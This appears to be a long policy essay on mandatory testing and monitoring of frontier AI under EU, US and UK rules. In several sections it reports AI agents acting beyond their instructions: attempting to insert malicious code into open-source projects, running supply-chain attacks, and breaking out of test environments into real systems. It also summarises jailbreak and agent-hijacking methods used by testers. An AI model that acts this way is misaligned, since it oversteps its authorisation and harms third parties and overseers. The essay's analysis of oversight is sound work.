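# Mandatory evaluation and monitoring of frontier AI: whether it reduces risk or gives misusers more to exploit

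## What is being required, and what could be misused

Mandatory evaluation and monitoring of frontier AI means legally requiring developers of the most capable AI models to test them or let others test them, and to report the results. Some proposals would also require developers to hold back a release until an authority approves it. The European Union already has laws of this kind, and lawmakers in the United States are considering proposals. Supporters expect compulsory testing to catch dangers that developers overlook or conceal. Critics reply that each additional outside tester could lose a copy of the model or cause an accident with it, and that authorities could use the power to block releases to bully companies.

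### Models, weights and safeguards

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. In May 2026, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as examples in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, but the list was out of date within months. In an older, influential definition, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, used the term for highly capable models, trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. They deliberately wrote "could" because many of the precautions they proposed apply before anyone knows whether a given model is dangerous. They excluded narrow systems, such as one that designs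 toxic molecules, because they argued that more targeted rules suit those better. They also conceded that their definition was too imprecise for a statute.

Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, called the model's weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without its developer and train it further. Developers of closed models keep the weights and let customers send prompts and read the answers, while developers of open-weight models let anyone download the weights.

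Safeguards are measures that make a model refuse harmful requests or that block them. OpenAI describes its protection against cyber abuse as layers: training that teaches the model to refuse, classifiers (programs that screen for forbidden activity while the model is in use), and detection work that finds and disrupts abusers afterwards. Only the trained refusals are stored in the weights, so a thief who copies the weights avoids the other two layers and can then try to remove the refusals with further training.

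Users can also get round a model's safeguards without obtaining a copy of the model, by using clever prompts called jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reported that outside and internal testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards of its model Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic also suspected that no provider can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

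This is why testers ask for a reduced-safeguard version. If a model refuses to help plan a cyberattack, the tester learns that the safeguard held against that prompt, but very little about what the model could do for someone who got past it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research organisation that tests frontier models. In October 2024, its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* asked for a "Helpful Only" version alongside the one the public will get, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, and a way to fine-tune the model, which means training it further for a task. The aim is to get close to the most that a determined attacker could do with the model. AISI admitted that it was still a long way from being able to claim this.

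A test from December 2026 shows the benefit of the method. AISI built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with proper security and no planted way in, and had three OpenAI models try to break into it. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI warns in the abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that it had disabled the cyber safeguards, so the scores do not describe what a member of the public would get. But with the safeguards on, nobody could have told whether a low score came from a weak model or a strong filter.

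### Testing, monitoring, access and enforcement

Debates about "oversight" tend to run together four activities that carry different dangers.

Testing is a structured exercise with a beginning and an end. Zero Energy, for example, tests one network over a set number of runs and produces a score. A test shows how a model performs at one point in time. In 2024, AISI thought the science was too new for outside evaluations to certify a model as safe.

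Monitoring is the ongoing collection of information about chips, training runs, models in use or the people who use them. Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it could study and stop jailbreaks. A government can also receive what a company's monitoring finds. According to Mint's *'We'll begin restoring access tomorrow'*, which cites Reuters, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in mid-2026 that Anthropic had agreed to inform the government of any malicious activity. Records accumulate for as long as monitoring continues, and many of them are about customers.

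Access is what a developer gives outsiders so that they can examine its model. It ranges from sending prompts to holding the full weights. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute can, as a "trusted testing partner", disable classifiers that stay on for the general public. Access and testing usually occur together, but a law could require a developer to test its own model and publish the results without giving anyone else access. Access can also continue after the test if nobody remembers to revoke it.

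Enforcement power is the authority to compel information, fine a developer, or delay, restrict or withdraw a model. The clearest case so far came on 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 from every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including the company's own foreign staff. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to comply. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the concern. It understood the concern to be a narrow jailbreak that turned up minor flaws other public models could also find, but both claims come from the company under the order. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

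The US order stopped a model through export controls rather than a testing law, while AISI tests models but has no power to stop them. A person can therefore support one of these measures and oppose another, as several of the people most affected do. According to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the government picking the customers". Anthropic objects to the June order but says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process. The draft bill it took to US lawmakers in October, described in The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, has separate provisions for compulsory testing, independent evaluators and a power to block.

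### Three ways oversight can add risk

Theft or leakage through the overseer happens when somebody obtains a model, or dangerous knowledge about it, from the tester or regulator. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Knowledge can leak too. AISI notes that evaluators hold sensitive information about how to draw out harmful capabilities and remove safeguards, and that their work may produce systems more dangerous than the ones they received.

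Hurel and colleagues list seven threats, from copying the weights to stealing a tester's credentials. They acknowledge that some are hypothetical and that their examples do not necessarily come from outside evaluation. LLaMA is the only example in which a model was lost through an outside tester. Google supported the project. The project does not cover government regulators, so it does not measure how well a public authority would guard what it holds.

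An accident during a test is harm that nobody intended. Hurel and colleagues distinguish unintentional compromise, such as a wrongly configured server, from model misbehaviour, where the model acts against its developer's intentions. Test accidents can involve both. In July 2026, AISI ran a cyber exercise 122 times with internet access and with the developers' classifiers off. AISI found that in 10 of those runs, AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, including an attempt to slip malicious code into a public open-source project. Some of the prompts contained errors that led the agent to believe the task had no legitimate solution. In other runs, the agent went out of bounds even with correct instructions. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, partly because a human maintainer refused the code.

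Those who hold oversight authority can abuse it by using it for purposes other than safety, such as punishing a critic or favouring a competitor. This doesn't require stealing or breaking anything, and it may be legal. The June order shows why companies worry. Mint reports that the US Department of Defense cancelled a $200 million deal with Anthropic in January after the company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon later designated the company a "supply chain risk". These events don't establish the Commerce Department's motive for the June order, but a developer that has quarrelled with its government and then receives an order without detailed reasons cannot tell whether it is a safety decision or a reprisal.

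The activities a law requires determine which of these dangers it creates. Wider access gives thieves more places to try, and more testing creates more chances for an accident. Monitoring accumulates records that can leak or that a government can exploit, and enforcement power makes coercion possible. A law that only required developers to test their own models and publish a summary would add very little risk of theft through an overseer, because the overseer would hold very little to steal.

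### The right comparison

Governments were testing frontier models well before most developers had any duty to let them. AISI says that it and its American counterpart jointly evaluated Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before deployment, both in late 2024, and it calls its work with those two companies voluntary. It also cites memoranda between the UK government and Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere that include commitments to work with the institute. Hurel and colleagues count 30 models that AISI assessed between 2023 and 2025. The US government and AISI took part in the attacks on Fable 5's safeguards before its launch.

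The effect of a mandate is the difference it makes compared with this voluntary testing. Let B be the harm that compulsory oversight would prevent but voluntary testing would not, and C the harm from thefts, accidents and abuses that would happen only because of the mandate. Considering only risk, and not cost or delay, the mandate is worth having if B is greater than C.

Suppose five companies build frontier models and four of them already admit government testers. The benefits of a law that compels the fifth to admit them include fixes for the dangers that testers find there and any deeper access or firmer follow-up at the other four, but not what testers were already finding at those four. The law's drawbacks include any new accounts, copies and staff, but not the risk of a break-in through existing arrangements.

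AISI's discoveries and the July accident both came from voluntary tests, so it is a mistake, and an easy one, for supporters of mandates to cite the discoveries as proof that mandates work or for opponents to cite the accident as a harm caused by a mandate.

The baseline can also change. Companies can withdraw their voluntary cooperation, which would make a mandate more valuable than it looks today. Cooperation is not always fully voluntary, either. CNA reports that OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request. The government had just shut down a rival's models, so its request carried some pressure.

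C could even be negative. Hurel and colleagues describe the security risks of outside access as poorly mapped and inadequately standardised, so a law that set decent security rules for testers might make existing testing safer.

Thieves can steal weights from developers even without mandatory oversight, so any theft risk that oversight adds should be compared with that existing risk. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin wrote in December 2026 that it seemed "entirely possible" that the Chinese government was already stealing weights from American companies. This is conjecture. If he is right, keeping another copy in a government laboratory adds less danger from China than one might fear, though it still gives other thieves another place to steal from.

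### A hard case: an unreleased model with its filters off

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public, AISI tested whether the model would go beyond its instructions during a cyber exercise (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). AISI turned off the model's cyber classifiers and ran the test in Petri, a tool that uses other language models to simulate the whole environment, so that no action could reach a real system.

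Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which corrupts software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of its runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol managed this in only 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack. Astra still did so occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to listed, local parts of the environment. AISI's main reservation was that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

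Evaluation creates a risk of theft or leaks. An intruder at AISI might gain access to an unreleased model with its filters off, along with transcripts of how it attacks. How bad that would be depends on the form of access. The list of access needs AISI published in 2024 includes fine-tuning through the developer's interface but not possession of the weights. A thief with a tester's credentials could therefore use the model until somebody noticed, but could not simply copy the weights. AISI limits the risk with need-to-know groups, code names and regular penetration tests of its own systems. The risk already exists under voluntary cooperation, and a mandate would add to it by bringing in more testers or demanding deeper access than developers now grant.

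Unlike AISI's July exercise, the simulation removed the danger of an accident on the live internet. Neither outcome depended on whether testing was compulsory. Developers have had such accidents in their own tests. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI agents broke out of an internal evaluation and into the AI platform Hugging Face, and that Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three organisations after a misconfiguration left a testing environment open to the internet. CyberScoop reports that Irregular, a private testing firm, also told OpenAI about models exceeding their boundaries.

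Evaluators will continue to make mistakes. Mathur notes that a set-up error in the Zero Energy test gave the models more access to the simulated network than AISI had intended, but internet access was off, so the error made the results less clear without exposing anyone outside the test. More compulsory tests would probably mean more accidents, unless the law also required this kind of containment. If the law required it for developers' own tests too, the total number of accidents could fall.

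Abuse of power is the risk that depends most on what a mandate contains. AISI tested Astra as a research body with no authority over the release, so it had nothing to threaten OpenAI with. If AISI could veto the release, the risk would arise immediately. Some risk exists even without a veto, as Anthropic found in June.

The Astra test also raises a case that doesn't quite fit the definitions. A government that tests a model with its filters off learns how to use it for attacks, and could use that knowledge itself. The overseer would then be the misuser, even though nothing had leaked to an outsider and nobody had coerced a company. This case belongs with abuse of power, although the only power involved is access, which a developer may have granted voluntarily.

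## What the rules in force let authorities see and stop

AISI could test GPT-6 Astra with its classifiers off because OpenAI agreed to it. Among the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom, only the EU has a law in force that lets a public authority demand access to a frontier model over the developer's objection. The European Commission, the EU's executive, holds this power but had not publicly reported using it by early December 2026. American state laws require developers to publish and report information, while the American and British governments test models only with developers' consent.

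### Who must test under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Its heaviest duties for models fall on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A provider is a company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

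Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). They must also reduce the risks they find, protect their models against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them.

Article 55 doesn't require an outsider to do the testing. That requirement comes from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025. The Code is voluntary, and signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* explains that a provider that doesn't sign has to meet its obligations another way. The Commission says the Code's safety chapter matters only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models.

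The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, summarises the relevant appendices in *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Signatories must have qualified, independent outsiders assess their models for systemic risk, unless they have already shown the model to be comparably safe or cannot find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. In November 2026, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, told reporters that the Act obliges companies with very capable models to use outside experts. That is true of signatories with no exemption, but Article 55 does not go that far.

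The Code also requires that evaluators get "appropriate" access to the model, but does not define how deep that access must be. The institute's summary gives examples such as the model's internal activations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safety measures. One signatory could give its tester that version while another offered little more than the ability to send prompts, and both could claim to comply. The provider initially decides what access is appropriate, and it would be up to the AI Office to object.

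### How the Commission can reach a model

The Commission normally starts by requesting documents. Article 91 of the Act lets it require information from a provider, which risks a fine if its answers are incomplete or misleading. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes this power as the foundation of the enforcement scheme, because the AI Office cannot otherwise judge whether a provider is meeting its obligations.

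The European Commission's text of *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, either to check compliance if the information it has gathered is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks at EU level. The Act's scientific panel of independent experts can prompt an investigation by raising an alert, but the words "in particular" mean that the Office can act without an alert. The Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission's request to the provider must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, and set a deadline.

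Article 92 mentions programming interfaces and source code but not weights. In July 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) settled that the Commission may request access to the weights and to the infrastructure that hosts the model, as well as the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a test. The request may extend to everything the provider's own employees can access. The provider must also remove technical constraints that would materially impede the evaluation, which could plausibly include classifiers that block a tester's prompts.

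Access has to suit the objectives of the evaluation, so an inquiry into missing paperwork would hardly justify a demand for the weights. The regulation leaves open whether "access to model weights" means copying them to the Commission's machines or inspecting them on the provider's, and the Commission has to specify the conditions in each decision. Whether the weights are copied is the most important detail for the risk of theft, since only a copy would create a new place to steal them from.

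The European Commission may also require a provider to switch off any logging that could track what inspectors do, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. This prevents the provider from learning the test questions and preparing its next model for them. But it also removes a record that could help the provider notice an intruder using an inspector's account. The regulation does not require the Commission to keep its own log.

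### Secrecy duties on inspectors

The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It has to consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the expert has had contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months. It would therefore have to consider a private testing firm's work for OpenAI, but past contracts do not automatically disqualify an expert. The provider may submit reasoned objections to an expert but cannot veto the appointment.

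Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires both officials and appointed experts to keep professional secrecy. *Recital 167* of the AI Act lists what that secrecy should protect, including trade secrets, intellectual property and national security. Recitals only explain a law, but Article 78 of the Act requires authorities to request no more data than they strictly need, secure it adequately and delete it once they no longer need it. The July regulation applies the same obligations to experts. The Commission must assess an expert's security protocols before the appointment and can end the appointment if the expert fails to maintain adequate security measures.

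These rules protect better against officials disclosing information than against skilled attackers stealing it. "Adequate" security is a general standard, and the regulation sets no technical level that an expert's systems must meet before the expert may handle a frontier model's weights. The Commission could set strict conditions case by case, but a developer won't know how strict they are until the Commission issues its decision.

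### How the Commission can stop a model

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 93*, the Commission may request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, "where necessary and appropriate". It can also request measures to reduce a risk, but only where an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. The clause on withdrawal has no such condition. Read literally, it would let the Commission request a withdrawal without testing the model, though a court might well want evidence that the withdrawal was necessary.

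A provider that ignores a request can be fined. The maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The higher figure applies, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, so the percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to answer.

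Under the July regulation, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including an order that keeps a model off the market. It can do this only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers, and it has made an initial finding that the provider has broken the Act. Providers don't need approval to release a model, so the Commission has to act if it wants to prevent a release.

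### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data, a copyright matter with little bearing on catastrophic risk.

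On 11 September, after journalists asked about OpenAI's runaway agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models "in extreme cases", though no recall followed. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers it new that the Commission publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

The Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which of them happened in Europe, which models caused them and how the companies had changed their practices, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

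The companies had sent incident reports, as the Act requires, but Virkkunen said that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she says that the companies themselves are sometimes unaware of what their agents are doing. A duty to report can't produce information the developer doesn't have. Access to the model might not have helped either, because the missing facts concerned what agents had done in earlier tests, and a new evaluation would not recover them.

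In November, Virkkunen still spoke of investigations as a possible next step after information requests, although some October headlines had described all this as an investigation. In an open letter to EU leaders, reported by Uuk, several civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers such as Stuart Russell call on the Commission to go on to evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also complain that the most demanding obligations rest on what providers declare about themselves.

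The Commission may not have authority over every case. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asks whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about the Act's scope. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but does not exempt "testing in real world conditions". An agent that escapes from a sealed test has reached the real world, but its developer never meant to test it there, so it is unclear whether the exemption applies.

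The same exclusion matters for unreleased models, as Astra was when AISI examined it. Stan writes that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but a provider could argue against this under Article 2(8). Until a court or the Commission settles the question, the EU's power is more certain over models already on sale than over unreleased ones, which might be the most useful to inspect.

### US states: disclosure, audits and tests

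A state can require a developer to disclose how it manages risk, or have an auditor check that the developer did what it promised, but neither is a test of the model itself. Suppose a developer publishes a plan to check whether each model can help with biological weapons, and an auditor confirms that its staff ran every check in the plan. If the checks were weak, the model may still be dangerous even though the developer complied.

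California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on AI transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The institute, a conservative think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and it places further duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a new model, a report on their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by disclosing this.

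Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Larger developers also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The public never sees these summaries. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, but no state official can use the law to run a developer's model or prevent its release.

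Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe the approach as trusting companies to design their own practices while giving public bodies the means to verify the companies' claims. Verification is less developed so far, and they say California still needs to strengthen its evaluation system and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They defend SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence for later policy, which is a modest and fairly persuasive claim to make for a law without inspection powers.

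New York's RAISE Act is similar but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits of compliance, but these begin only in 2028. As of December 2026, neither New York's reporting duty nor Illinois's audit duty has produced any results to assess.

Two other California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern the people who evaluate AI systems. In the versions legislators considered in 2025, SB 813 would have had the state designate private bodies to certify models whose developers applied, and AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state. Such measures could improve audits without giving the government access to any model.

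### Washington's voluntary arrangements

The main federal testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart in the Commerce Department. It has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. CAISI has run more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The developers also give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards, and the newer agreements allow tests in classified settings.

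CAISI therefore gets a kind of access that no American law requires. Meta is not among the five, and CAISI can't make it join. The total of 40 evaluations roughly shows how much testing takes place, but not how many tests found a serious problem or changed a release.

President Trump added a second route on 2 June 2026 with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It directed agencies to build a classified benchmark for models' cyber capabilities and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, decides which models qualify. Developers may then choose to give the government up to 30 days' access before they release the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The public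 launch may come later.

The order requires protections for whatever developers share, including confidentiality, cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders. But its closing provisions state that it creates no right anyone can enforce against the government. If a developer's model leaked from a federal agency, the developer could not sue under the order alone and would need a contract or another law.

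Section 3(c) of the order states that the section does not authorise compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. The law firm Ropes & Gray calls the order "voluntary in form" in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), but some critics claim that it amounts to licensing in practice. The disclaimer covers only that section, which deals with frontier models, and the order elsewhere leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

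Outsiders also have little way to check how the government applies the order. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that there is no public definition of a covered frontier model, and that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres act as independent assessors, while the agencies make the final decision. A detailed public benchmark for hacking could help attackers, which is a reason to keep the standard secret, but this doesn't explain why the order also gives no criteria for trusted partners.

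The agencies finished the testing framework by the order's deadline at the start of August, according to a White House official cited in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). Stanciuc also reports that talks on the next steps were under way. Participation remained voluntary even though AI agents had broken into real companies weeks earlier.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed another accord, which the Associated Press reported as an agreement to "self-police". It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. This accord is also voluntary, so a company could drop its auditor without breaking the law, though it would be breaking a public promise. At the start of December, members of Congress were still drafting and reworking their bills, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy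 Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### Compulsory access in December 2026

The United Kingdom's AISI is perhaps the most active public tester, but no statute guarantees its access to models, so that access lasts only as long as developers agree to it. The European Commission has extensive legal powers, but so far no publicly known evaluation has used them.

| Arrangement | Must a developer open its model to an authority? | Who tests or checks | What developers must report | Who can stop a model under it |
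|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Yes, if the Commission formally requests access; no request publicly known | The provider; outside evaluators under the Code; the AI Office or its experts | Serious incidents; documents and answers on request | The Commission, by restriction, withdrawal, recall or interim order |
| California, SB 53 | No | The developer | Risk framework, release reports, critical incidents, summaries of internal-use risks | Nobody |
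| New York, RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | No | The developer | Safety framework and incidents | Nobody |
| Illinois, SB 315 | No; annual compliance audits from 2028 | The developer, then auditors | Safety framework and incidents | Nobody |
| CAISI agreements | No; five developers have agreed to it | CAISI | Nothing by law | Nobody |
| US executive order and August framework | No; voluntary access for up to 30 days | Federal agencies, with the NSA director setting the threshold | Nothing by law | Nobody, though the Commerce Department has used export controls |
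| White House accord, September 2026 | No | The company and its outside auditor | Nothing by law | Nobody |
| UK, AISI | No; access by consent | AISI | Nothing by law | Nobody |

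## The case that compulsory testing lowers catastrophic risk

In the United States and the United Kingdom, outsiders can test a frontier model before its release only if the developer lets them. The argument for compelling developers has four premises:

1. Testers can find dangerous capabilities before anyone comes to harm.
2. Outsiders find dangers that developers miss or understate.
3. Developers and governments act on these findings, so what reaches the public is safer.
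4. Voluntary access is too weak to secure these benefits.

Without the last premise, the argument supports outside testing but not a law that compels it.

### Finding dangers before they cause harm

When a model completes a dangerous task in a test, the tester knows that it can do at least that much. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, call this a lower bound on the model's capabilities. If testers establish the bound before release, the developer can strengthen the safeguards before misusers get access.

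Some harm can happen before launch, though. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a safety test. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argued soon afterwards that public release was no longer the important barrier, because a misaligned model (one whose goals conflict with its developer's) could already do harm during training or internal tests. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* quotes him and reports that some evaluators want outsiders to test models during training. Hobbhahn's argument is a good objection to a law that requires only one test just before launch, but not to one that also requires earlier tests. In 2024, AISI had already suggested testing when a model surpasses the previous best during training, after major updates, and when outsiders discover new ways to draw out its abilities.

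Developers also try to anticipate dangers by looking for precursors. For example, they might check whether a model can find software flaws, as a warning that it may later be able to exploit them unaided. Barnett and Thiergart consider this unreliable. The gap between the precursor and the danger may be so short that no scheduled test falls within it, or both abilities may arrive together because the same improvement caused them. More frequent tests would help only in the first case.

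### What outsiders have found

In July 2025, CAISI worked with OpenAI on the security of ChatGPT Agent, which uses websites and software on a customer's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new security flaws but at first thought them useless to an attacker. CAISI then combined them with an agent hijacking attack, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read. The combination worked about half the time. A sophisticated attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the customer on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI had seen the product early but attacked the released version, so the fix apparently came after launch.

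From May 2025, AISI attacked the safeguards that stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, including universal jailbreaks against the monitoring system. OpenAI changed its product settings, corrected how it enforced its policies and retrained some classifiers. AISI still found universal attacks by the end, but developing one triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary attacker before they finished.

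Anthropic gave US CAISI and UK AISI early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen for jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that testers could get past them by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the material. The testers also built a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges by encoding them. Anthropic restructured the safeguards in response, instead of patching only that jailbreak.

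Governments can contribute knowledge that a software company lacks. Anthropic says its work on nuclear safeguards combined its own technical skills with the expertise of the US National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories. But outside experts need not work for a government. The technology site VentureBeat reports that before OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, 16 researchers with doctorates relevant to biosafety attacked it at the company's request. Of their 110 attempts, 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds, and engineers used the findings to write fixes.

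It's hard to know how many of these flaws the developers would have found on their own. OpenAI says only that outside experts help it spot issues it "might otherwise miss". It also gave AISI advantages that real attackers lack, such as unpublished details of the safeguards and freedom from account bans. It concedes that malicious users would have struggled to reach some of the failures. The number of reports therefore overstates how much danger the tests removed.

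Most of these findings were also weaknesses in safeguards or ordinary product security. None showed that a model the developer thought harmless could help cause a catastrophe. Private researchers find product flaws without special access from a government. In June 2026, according to the trade publication SecurityWeek, the security company Zenity showed OpenAI how an attacker could command a hidden AI agent by email, and OpenAI fixed the flaw within days.

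The evidence that developers understate dangers is weaker than the evidence that they miss flaws. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, reviewed what leading companies had published. Meta publicly described its tests of Llama 3.1 for chemical, biological and nuclear risks in a single sentence, which reported no meaningful help to malicious actors but didn't say whether the safeguards were on. Google published results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards on, while OpenAI gave detailed results for o1 both with and without them. The models reviewed are now old, and vague reporting doesn't prove that a company hid anything, but readers could not have told if one had.

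### Whether findings change what developers release

The 2025 cases led to fixes, but the evidence that outside tests caused them comes largely from the companies themselves. UK AISI welcomed both companies' posts and described its part in the work, which confirms the collaboration but does not independently verify every fix. The companies' accounts are plausible because a company gains little from crediting someone else with finding its mistakes, although it does gain from looking cooperative.

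The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 shows that outside researchers' findings can lead to restrictions on a model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the US government imposed controls three days after the model's release, after learning of a report by Amazon researchers. The researchers had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after the government lifted its controls.

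The order and the suspension are on the public record, but how much they improved safety is disputed. Anthropic says that every other model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, the restriction removed very little danger. It also had a drawback, because the new classifier blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic adds that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* also attributes this verdict to Anthropic, so the press coverage is not a second source.

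Part of the problem was that governments and developers had no common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since drafted one with several partners. The scale scores a jailbreak on how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily they can turn it into a working attack, and how easily they can discover it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4. A jailbreak that takes attackers no further than their existing tools is level 0, whatever its other scores.

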